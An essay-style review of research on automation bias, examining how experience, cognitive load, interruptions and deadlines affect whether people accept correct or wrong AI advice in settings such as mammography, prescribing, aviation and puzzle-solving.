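In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

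| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and Sánchez notes that systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than the simulated one appeared to. Every image came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the suggestions were right but didn't vary how busy the radiologists were.

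Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3 per cent among very experienced ones. With 30 readings per group, these figures are imprecise, but they fit the idea that knowledge makes a bad suggestion easier to spot. This comparison did not include readers' load either.

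People can also treat the absence of a warning as a recommendation. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. They also looked at these images less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have taken the missing prompt to mean there was little to look for.

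Some people evaluate the evidence correctly and follow the AI anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates in a simulation. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. A loan officer might likewise conclude that an applicant can afford a loan but decline it because the system recommended doing so, and more time to read the file wouldn't prevent that.

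### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring means starting from a number or answer that is already available and ending up too close to it. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Similarly, a loan officer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 25 per cent might settle on 15 after seeing the system's estimate of 8. Unlike someone who simply accepts the system's estimate, she has done some thinking of her own, so a study that counts only full agreement would miss the effect.

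Some evidence suggests that load makes anchoring worse, but only for certain anchors. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found in 2006 that people who were busy remembering letters adjusted less from starting points they had thought of themselves, such as 1776 when estimating the year George Washington became president. An AI's estimate comes from outside, and an outside number can also anchor people by bringing matching evidence to mind. It is less clear that load strengthens this effect. Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* that showing advice immediately may encourage anchoring. Asking people for their own answer first gives them another anchor, which could make them too reluctant to accept good advice.

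### Assuming that machines are objective

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed in 2008 that people apply a "machine heuristic", judging output to be accurate and unbiased because it comes from a machine. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, people who believed this more strongly were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine travel agent than to a human one. An applicant might use the same rule to judge that a computer's refusal was fair, since a computer can't dislike him. The rule fails when a system has learned from biased decisions, because the system will consistently repeat their bias.

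This heuristic is hard to distinguish from ordinary respect for advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. But Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. None of these experiments varied load, so they can't show whether a busy person is more likely to assume that a machine is objective.

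### Reading confidence as correctness

Many AI systems display a confidence score, and people may take a high score as a sign that the recommendation is right. Cau and Spano tested this with 288 people, who each decided on eight loan applications after eight practice rounds with feedback. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in testing, and most also got an explanation.

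A high confidence score multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4. For example, someone who agreed with 60 per cent of low-confidence recommendations would agree with about 84 per cent of high-confidence ones. People also rated high-confidence cases as easier, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Yet when participants who had explanations ranked what mattered to their decisions, they put the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. They may not have noticed how much the confidence score affected them.

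Cau and Spano measured load with a single question about difficulty and did not manipulate it. The confidence score may have affected load, so the finding doesn't show that busy people rely on such scores more. The loan applications also differed, and those that a model classifies with high confidence may be clearer to people too, which would make them feel easier regardless of the score shown.

Using an AI's confidence as a shortcut fails when that confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and may not help much even when it does. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which people guessing others' incomes followed the AI's predictions more often when its confidence was high. The experiment found no evidence that the confidence scores made people's decisions more accurate.

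### Taking fluency or an explanation as a sign of quality

Text that is easy to read can seem more likely to be true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed this in 1999 with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", which people judged true slightly more often when the colours made them easy to read. A language model can write as smoothly about a bad loan as about a good one, so its fluency gives a loan officer little evidence that the advice is right. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people follow AI advice less critically, but found no study that tested this directly.

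People may also be satisfied by the presence of an explanation without considering its content. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 93 per cent agreed when it came with the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The empty reason made no difference when the person had 20 pages, apparently because people paid more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a nutrition app and found that people trusted them about as much as real ones, though the study had only 30 participants.

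In other experiments, people used the content of explanations, as they did with the highlighted routes in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Cau and Spano included counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change to get the opposite result. People found these harder to understand, but they agreed with the AI more and reported less load when it was right. Longer, more detailed explanations can themselves add load, but none of these experiments added a separate load to test whether people then paid less attention to the content.

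### Keeping the AI's mistakes after it is gone

A person who accepts an AI's answers for long enough may learn its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people decide whether pictures of tissue showed a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type, where the colours were split 40 to 60.

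In their first experiment, with 169 students, people using the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples of that type, compared with 0.69 for people working alone. In the next experiment, with 199 people, those who had used the AI then continued without it. Their error rate on that type fell from 35 per cent to 18 per cent, but people who had never had the AI made mistakes on only 5 or 6 per cent. Those who had used the AI also tended to apply its bias to new, evenly split samples, which it had never classified.

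Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, people who started alone had an error rate of 7 per cent on the difficult type, which rose to 37 per cent once they had the AI's help. Those who started with the AI had an error rate of 37 per cent, then 33 per cent when they worked without it. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, which means many kept using its answers even though they knew it was unreliable.

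Vicente and Matute did not manipulate load. The AI's coloured labels were easier to take in than 2,500 mixed cells, which may be why people relied on them at first. But copying to save effort does not easily explain the later mistakes, because people no longer had labels to copy. They may have learned a new rule from the labels, or needed time to start examining samples carefully again.

von Felten and colleagues found a similar carry-over in their disease-screening experiment. They were interested in base-rate neglect, a shortcut in which people judge by how well the symptoms fit a disease and ignore how common the disease is. Participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue, and they knew that dengue was very rare in Europe. One AI had learned from equal numbers of each disease, and another mostly from dengue cases. The researchers selected the trials so that both AIs were right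 half the time.

Before getting advice, people chose dengue less often than a cold, so they weren't ignoring its rarity. Advice from the balanced AI lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, whereas advice from the unbalanced AI raised those odds by more than half. With the unbalanced AI, people also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw its advice. With the balanced AI, they chose it less often over time, and their choices came closer to the real frequencies.

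People were also worse at telling good advice from bad when it came from the unbalanced AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 12 per cent of cases, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 25 per cent. With the balanced AI, the figures were 55 and 42 per cent. Load was the same throughout by design, so these differences came from the advice.

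### When a shortcut is accurate

How well a shortcut works depends on the cue it uses. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein showed in 1996 that a rule using only the single best available cue identified the larger of two German cities about as accurately as methods that combined all the cues. For the loan officer, the system's recommendation may be such a cue. Suppose the system is right on 80 files in 100, and under load she accepts 85 per cent of its right recommendations and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. She would decide 76 files correctly, compared with 80 if she accepted every recommendation.

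Physicians faced a similar choice in a trial that Sánchez reviews. Fifty of them worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored a median of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would have done better on those cases by copying its answers.

Confidence scores can also help a busy person decide what to check. Suppose half of the 100 recommendations have a confidence of 95 per cent and half have 65 per cent, and the scores are accurate. About 20 recommendations are then wrong, most of them in the low-confidence half. If the officer has time to check 50 files and catches 70 per cent of the mistakes in them, checking files at random leaves about 13 mistakes, while checking the low-confidence half leaves about 8. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, checking the low-confidence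 half also leaves about 13.

Whether copying an AI helps depends on how well the person would do alone. In Vicente and Matute's study, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, but people working alone classified nearly all the samples correctly, so copying it could only lower their accuracy. An AI with the same accuracy could be useful on a harder problem. The AI's mistakes were also all on one type of sample. A lending system that is right on 83 per cent of files could similarly wrongly reject every self-employed applicant, and an officer who relied on its average accuracy would turn them all away.

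How harmful a shortcut looks in an experiment depends on how often the researchers make the AI wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was wrong on half the hotel reviews, so its yes-or-no answers were no more accurate than a coin toss. Load that pushes people towards accepting such advice can't improve their decisions, but it could if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time.

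## Experiments that occupy people with a second task

Most experiments on shortcuts let people concentrate on the advice. The direct way to study distracted people, such as a loan officer whose phone keeps ringing, is to give participants a second task while they use the aid. Researchers have rarely done this with AI advice, and their results don't agree. The oldest such experiments come from aviation, where people often have to watch automated systems while doing other things.

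### Watching automation while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation. An automatic routine detected some system malfunctions, and people had to catch the rest while steering by hand and managing the fuel. The routine's reliability stayed low, stayed high, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

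After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people using the one whose reliability changed. When people had no steering or fuel to manage, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The lapse seems to have required both competing tasks and constant reliability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

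Steering takes up a person's eyes as well as their working memory, though. Someone following a moving target can miss a temporary warning on a gauge because they are looking elsewhere, whereas the loan officer's recommendation stays on her screen until she deals with it. The aviation results therefore apply more directly to someone who supervises a stream of automatic decisions and steps in when one goes wrong than to the loan officer. Overreliance can also occur without a second task, since the radiologists and maze solvers described earlier had only one task.

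### Interrupting people who prescribe medicines

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested an aid whose advice stays until the user responds. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases the system correctly warned about it. In three others it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The remaining three cases had no warnings. The students had heard that the system was highly accurate and only occasionally wrong, but half of the cases with warnings had wrong ones. They could look up every medicine in a built-in reference.

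In one case of each kind, a second task interrupted the students while they were looking at drug information. They had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before continuing. Another case of each kind was longer, with eight medicines instead of three.

| Case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no warnings | Missed it, wrong warnings | Left out a safe medicine after a false warning |
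|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Short, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Wrong warnings did a lot of damage, but the interruption did not measurably add to it. Students obeyed somewhat fewer wrong warnings when interrupted, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .08), and they obeyed about 92 per cent of correct warnings with or without the interruption. So there is no sign that the interruption made them worse at telling correct warnings from wrong ones.

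This is weaker evidence against an effect of load than it looks. Lyell and colleagues chose a sample size to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of ten points. The second task also ended before students resumed prescribing, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen to remind them where they were. Lyell and colleagues suggest that a more demanding competing task might have given a different result. Because the interruption came while students were already looking at drug information, the study couldn't test whether busy people are less likely to look anything up in the first place.

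The results from the long cases are harder to dismiss, because students found these cases significantly more demanding than the short ones but did not follow more wrong warnings. However, they also didn't miss more dangerous medicines when they had no warnings, so the extra demand may not have made the problem much harder to spot. Lyell and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Goddard and colleagues, in which difficult cases lowered general practitioners' accuracy when they had no decision support but did not affect how often they took wrong advice.

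### Why people who miss errors can report less load

David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera returned to the prescribing data in 2018 to see whether high cognitive load explained the mistakes. But they found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced significantly lower load than students who caught it.

Checking takes effort, so a student who accepts the absence of a warning and moves on has an easier time than one who reads about each medicine. This seems a more likely explanation of the result than that the students needed more load. A third analysis of the experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), supports it. Students who missed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7 per cent of their time on the drug reference, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who caught it. The share was also lower when the system was switched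 on, at 26.6 per cent with wrong warnings and 18.2 per cent with right ones, compared with 34 per cent without warnings.

These differences are modest, and looking something up often didn't help. When a medicine triggered a false warning, 45.9 per cent of the students who opened its reference still obeyed the warning, although the reference contradicted it. Human factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Researchers who count only clicks on the evidence would record these students as having checked it.

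The same problem can hide a real effect of load. Suppose that 50 of 100 loan officers check their files and rate their load at 6, while the other 50 don't check and rate it at 3. The average is 4.5. Constant phone calls then add one point to everybody's load, but they also make 30 of the checkers stop checking. The 20 who still check report 7 and the other 80 report 4, for an average of 4.6. A researcher would conclude that the phone calls had barely increased anyone's load, even though they cut the number of people checking by more than half. Performance on the second task, or on cases without advice, would be a better test of whether the load was strong enough.

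### Pilots who follow prompts when they are busy

US Army pilots showed the pattern one might have expected from the students. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 experienced pilots did four simulated tasks at once, including tracking a target and answering radio calls. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70 per cent accurate in some trials and 90 per cent in others. When a pilot's performance on a task dropped too low, a prompt suggested switching the automation on.

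Pilots were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The average rating was 20.78 when they followed it and 15.85 when they didn't. Among the students, high load went with catching mistakes instead. The results probably differ because the pilots had to attend to four tasks, while much of the students' load came from the checking they chose to do.

The pilots' ratings still don't show that load caused them to comply, because someone struggling with a task may both feel busy and have a good reason to accept help. Ranes and colleagues also varied task difficulty, which had no significant effect on how much the pilots used automation. But this was a weak test, because every trial contained both easy and hard stretches and only their order varied.

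Accepting the help was also often sensible. Scores were about one point higher for each additional 10 per cent of the time that pilots used the automation. Worryingly, pilots used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent accurate as when it was 90 per cent accurate. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of accuracy may have seemed good enough to busy people. However, trials lasted only about five minutes, so pilots had little time to discover how accurate the automation was.

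### Taking advice and choosing an adviser

Two recent experiments tested the link between load and trust in algorithms more directly, with conflicting results. In *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 51 college students estimated weights with advice from an algorithm, under different levels of load and time pressure. Load had no significant effect on how far they adopted the advice. Time pressure made them rely on it more, though they rated their trust lower afterwards.

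With 51 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect of load. The adoption rate also doesn't show whether load changed how well students told good estimates from bad. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis, also found no effect on advice-taking, but it tried to create load with a time limit instead of a second task.

*Trust in AI Under Pressure*, a conference poster by De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues (2025), reports that cognitive load increases trust in AI. Participants faced 36 dilemmas about entertainment, practical matters such as law and money, and moral choices. For each, they chose between an answer labelled as coming from an expert AI system and one labelled as coming from a human expert. The researchers assigned the labels at random. The group that had to memorise eight digits before each dilemma and recall them afterwards trusted the AI more.

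This is one of the few results that bear on whether busy people fall back on the machine heuristic, but the evidence is weak. The poster's abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Also, because the labels were random, picking the AI's answer was never a mistake in itself.

Remembering digits might also raise the AI's share of choices by making people careless. Suppose people with nothing to remember pick the AI's answer 40 per cent of the time, because they somewhat prefer human experts. If remembering digits makes them choose carelessly on half the dilemmas, picking either answer with equal chance, the AI's share rises to 45 per cent. They would seem to trust AI more when they had only stopped paying attention to the labels. To rule this out, one would need to know whether the people remembering digits chose the AI more than half the time, or at least whether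 their choices became less consistent.

### How load can change trust over time

People also revise their trust in an AI system as they see it succeed and fail. Psychologists call this trust updating, and load could interfere with it in several ways. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which the journal *Human Factors* published online in August, examined whether load affects some routes of trust updating but not others. According to its subtitle, there is evidence for such selective effects. If they are real, an average trust score could hide much of load's effect.

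A simple learning rule from psychology makes it easier to see why:

new trust = old trust + α × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much the latest outcome counts. Suppose the loan officer's trust is 0.80 and the system makes a mistake. Her trust drops to 0.72 if α = 0.1 and to 0.40 if α = 0.5. If the system had been right, her trust would have risen to 0.82 or 0.90, respectively.

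Over many files, both versions of the officer will trust the system at about its true accuracy on average, but the one with the higher α will swing between suspicion and confidence. In the rational inattention example with λ = 0.5, she stopped checking once her belief in the system passed 0.88. Starting from a trust of 0.80, she passes that threshold after one correct recommendation if α is 0.5, and after five in a row if α is 0.1.

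Some evidence, though not from studies of AI advice, suggests that people under load give more weight to the latest outcome. In *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior*, people played a trust game, in which a player can gain by entrusting money to a partner but may lose it. The partner was really a computer program imitating a person. Some players also had to remember a string of characters or listen to a disturbing noise. Both kinds of load made players trust the partner less. Under load, the partner's last move also predicted players' choices better than the players' own earlier strategy did.

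Load lowered trust in that game, while De Marco and colleagues found more trust in AI under load. Both results can be right. A busy player in a trust game can keep her money in case her partner cheats, but someone who rejects AI advice usually has more work, because she then has to find the answer herself.

Load can also change how many of an AI's mistakes a person notices. A loan officer often gets no feedback on a loan for months, so at first she only learns about the mistakes she catches. If the system is wrong on 20 files in 100 and she catches 14 of them, it looks 86 per cent accurate to her. If she is busy and catches only 5, it looks 95 per cent accurate. She then trusts it more, even though she learns from each mistake she catches exactly as before, and she has less reason to check its work when she is no longer busy. An experiment that tells people after every trial whether the AI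 was right would remove this effect.

### Handing over part of the work

An overloaded person may want to hand some of the work to the AI. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) gave 52 students, 26 in each of two experiments, a task that takes up most people's attention. A screen showed 19 objects, with six marked as targets. The marks then vanished and all the objects moved around for 11 seconds. Afterward, the students had to pick out the targets they had chosen to follow. They gained a point for each correct choice and lost one for each mistake.

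In the first experiment, students chose to follow an average of 3.42 targets when they worked alone and 2.68 when a computer partner took the rest. They also tracked their targets more accurately when they had the partner. Students in the second experiment, who were told beforehand that the partner never made mistakes, showed a similar tendency.

Since the partner was perfect, the students would have scored best by giving it all six targets. They kept some for themselves, which is closer to underreliance than overreliance. Wahn and colleagues also had no easy version of the task for comparison, so the experiment shows that people under high load hand over some work, but not how much the load contributes to that. And because the partner never made mistakes, the experiment couldn't test whether people would have caught any.

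### Simulated people are no substitute

*Too Distracted to Think Straight?* (Glinkowski, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used simulated participants to test whether a second task makes young adults worse at judging AI-generated statements, the question closest to this section's subject. Glinkowski couldn't get ethics approval for human participants in time, so the study used GPT-5.5 to simulate 159 people between 18 and 25. Each simulated person judged ten statements, half of them false. Some had to do small text tasks before judging, such as writing a sentence in reverse word order.

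Accuracy was 87 per cent without chores, 84 per cent with one and 80 per cent with three. Glinkowski warns that this isn't direct evidence about real people. All 53 personas with the most chores rated their cognitive load at exactly 6.00, whereas human ratings vary widely between people. In trial runs with a small Llama model, every answer was right whatever the load. The size of the effect may therefore depend on how a model simulates a distracted person, or on how it handles longer prompts. The design could still be useful with human participants.

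### A trial now under way

In August 2026 Yunshu Cao registered *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial that will combine demanding conditions with wrong advice. Cao plans to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States. Each will do eight reasoning and decision tasks, some easy and some difficult, with AI recommendations that are right on some tasks and wrong on others. The main outcome is whether people give the correct answer, and participants will also rate their confidence. Data collection is scheduled to end in November 2026 and the study in February 2027.

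To see what the results could mean, suppose a person follows the AI with probability f, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise gives her own answer, which is right with probability a. Then

accuracy with right advice = f + (1 − f)a

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − f)a

The gap between the two is f, the share of advice she simply follows. This table uses invented values:

| Tasks | f | a | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Gap |
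|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 86% | 56% | 30 points |
| Difficult, people follow the AI as before | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Difficult, people follow the AI more | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Difficult, people follow the AI less | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

If difficulty lowers accuracy by the same amount with right and wrong advice, people find the tasks harder but don't rely on the AI more. A wider gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice on difficult tasks would suggest that they do. Relying on it more could still improve their overall accuracy. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the people in the third row would get 68 per cent of difficult tasks right, compared with 59 per cent for those in the second. A smaller gap could mean that people distrust advice on difficult tasks or examine it more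 closely. If accuracy doesn't change, the difficult tasks probably weren't hard enough to test the effect of difficulty.

People's confidence in their answers could help researchers interpret a wide gap. People who follow wrong advice on difficult tasks and feel sure of their answer have probably not noticed a problem. If their confidence drops, they may be following the AI because they have no better basis for an answer.

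The formulas assume that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. If people can partly tell the two apart, the gap reflects both that ability and their general willingness to follow advice. A condition without AI would help separate these by showing how often people get the answer right by themselves. However, the registered design gives everyone a recommendation on every task. Wrong advice may also be harder to recognise on a difficult task, even for someone with attention to spare.

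Although its title describes a study of cognitive load, the trial varies only task difficulty, which cognitive load theory calls intrinsic load. Harder tasks also require more knowledge and skill, so a positive result wouldn't show that the same people would follow more wrong advice on an easy task if a ringing phone distracted them.

### When a second task is likely to matter

A second task reduces checking only if it is demanding enough and continues while people judge the advice. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants steered and managed fuel throughout each session and missed many failures, whereas Lyell and colleagues' students did one short calculation and then went back to work. The effect also depends on how close people already are to giving up on checking, as in the rational inattention example. Remembering eight digits might make no difference when an officer has simple files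 but stop her from checking complicated ones.

Load should matter most when people can find the AI's mistakes, but only with some thought. Even with no warnings to mislead them, the medical students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, so many of them may have lacked knowledge more than attention. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitoring an automated system did worse when they had to remember the safe limits for rows of raw numbers than when the gauges had the danger zones marked. In a task like that, anything else people have to remember competes with what they need to remember to spot a mistake.

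An experiment can measure overreliance only if it gives people wrong advice and counts how often they accept it. Wahn and colleagues' computer partner was always right, De Marco and colleagues' dilemmas had no AI mistakes to catch, and the pilots' compliance rate combined useful help with poor help. Only the flight simulation and the prescribing study gave people a second task and counted how many of the aid's mistakes they missed. One found that the second task had a large effect, and the other found no effect.

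## Experiments that impose a deadline

A deadline gives a loan officer less time but, unlike a ringing phone, doesn't directly occupy her working memory. In practice it can do both, because people who feel rushed may worry about the clock or keep glancing at it. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people under moderate time pressure worked faster and looked at less information, and that under severe pressure they also switched to simpler ways of deciding.

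A deadline could make an officer worse at judging files, with or without an AI's advice. It could make her accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations. It could also make her keep whichever answer she had first, whether her own or the AI's. To tell these effects apart, an experiment needs to include decisions with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice.

### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

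*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on cognitive surrender, the paper's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, published by Shane Frederick in 2005, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

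The survey included a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale either way.

In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group opened it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

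The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points overall, but people opened the chatbot on only 53 per cent of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the people who opened it would have done as well alone as everyone else, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. So of every 80 puzzles on which they followed wrong advice, they would have got about 27 right on their own and the other 53 wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' measures would leave out any of those 53 cases where the person had already given the same wrong answer, but Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the advice.

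### What a 30-second limit changed

In the second study, all 485 participants had the chatbot on every puzzle but one. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the deadline lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent.

The deadline did not make people accept more wrong advice. Those who opened the chatbot followed 74.6 per cent of its wrong answers without a deadline and 72.3 per cent with one. The deadline reduced the share of right answers they followed from 80.3 to 67.4 per cent, though its effects on right and wrong advice did not differ significantly (p = .10). If the difference is real, it may be because people can accept the tempting wrong answer in a few seconds, while the right one looks odd until they work through the explanation.

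The formulas used earlier for Yunshu Cao's planned trial help to separate reliance from ability. They estimate the share of advice that people simply follow as accuracy when the advice is right minus accuracy when it is wrong. The table shows the results for the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Gap | Implied accuracy of people's own answers |
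|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80.0% | 20.4% | 60 points | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 71.3% | 12.1% | 59 points | 30% |

The deadline hardly changed the gap, but it made people's own answers much worse. The drop from 50 to 30 per cent is roughly the same as the drop on the puzzle people attempted without the chatbot. The 170 participants who rarely or never used the chatbot also did worse with a deadline, solving 34.0 per cent of puzzles, compared with 51.5 per cent without one. This suggests that the deadline made people worse at solving puzzles rather than more reliant on the AI.

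Yet Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure increased cognitive surrender in an analysis that pools their experiments (odds ratio 3.19, confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). This analysis compares following the wrong advice with rejecting it in favour of the right answer, and leaves out people who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. The shares below come from the changes they report, so the first row is approximate.

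| When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong | Followed it | Rejected it, answered correctly | Rejected it, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, pay or feedback | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 30-second deadline | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Pay and feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |

With a deadline, the share who followed wrong advice rose only from 76 to 80 per cent. The odds ratio is large mainly because far fewer people rejected the advice and found the right answer in time. The 80 per cent figure is higher than the 72.3 per cent in the second study's own results, so the two analyses seem to handle some puzzles differently.

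People in a hurry benefited a lot from correct advice. Frequent users who had 30 seconds and received correct advice did better than people who had unlimited time and no chatbot (71.3 per cent compared with 46.9 per cent). But the chatbot gave correct advice only about half the time.

### Pay, feedback and confidence

The third study had 450 participants and no deadline. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 per cent compared with 87.6). Their d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group. If pay and feedback had only made people suspicious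 of the chatbot, they would have followed less of its right advice too.

Pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. People with pay and feedback who got wrong advice solved only 45.5 per cent, so the chatbot's mistakes still lowered their accuracy a lot. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the results can't show which of the two helped. The money gave them a reason to check, as higher pay did in the maze experiments, and the feedback showed them chatbot mistakes that they might otherwise never have noticed.

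Using the chatbot made people more confident than their results justified. In the first study, it raised average confidence by nearly 12 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, but raised accuracy by only about 5 points, averaged over right and wrong advice. Confidence did not fall reliably among people whose chatbot was wrong more often. In the third study, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle, and people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. A loan officer's own confidence may therefore give her little warning that a recommendation is wrong.

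In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to correct it. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) followed wrong answers less often, as did people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test. But people who reason well are also better at solving the puzzles, so their advantage may come more from knowing the answer than from being vigilant. The results were less consistent in the individual studies. In the second study, trust in AI predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but the other two traits did not.

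### Is AI a third system of thought?

Dual-process theorists often call fast thinking System 1 and slow thinking System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, which reasons outside the brain. In their account, people can use it in two main ways, offloading and surrender. Someone who offloads hands over part of the work but keeps thinking, like an officer who has a chatbot add up an applicant's debts and then decides for herself. Someone who surrenders takes the AI's judgement as her own. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises the case for a new theory by noting that the older framework assumed all thinking happens inside the human mind.

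The results also fit ordinary advice-taking, which psychologists have studied since long before chatbots existed. Anyone who takes advice does better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. If people copied 60 per cent of their answers from a classmate, their accuracy would also differ by 60 points depending on whether the classmate was right. Shaw and Nave did not include a group that got the same answers from a human expert, so their experiments can't show that AI affects people differently from human advice.

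These experiments also infer surrender from the final answer. A participant who followed a wrong answer counts as having surrendered, even if she read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. In the theory, surrender means not deliberating, and the final answer alone can't show whether she deliberated.

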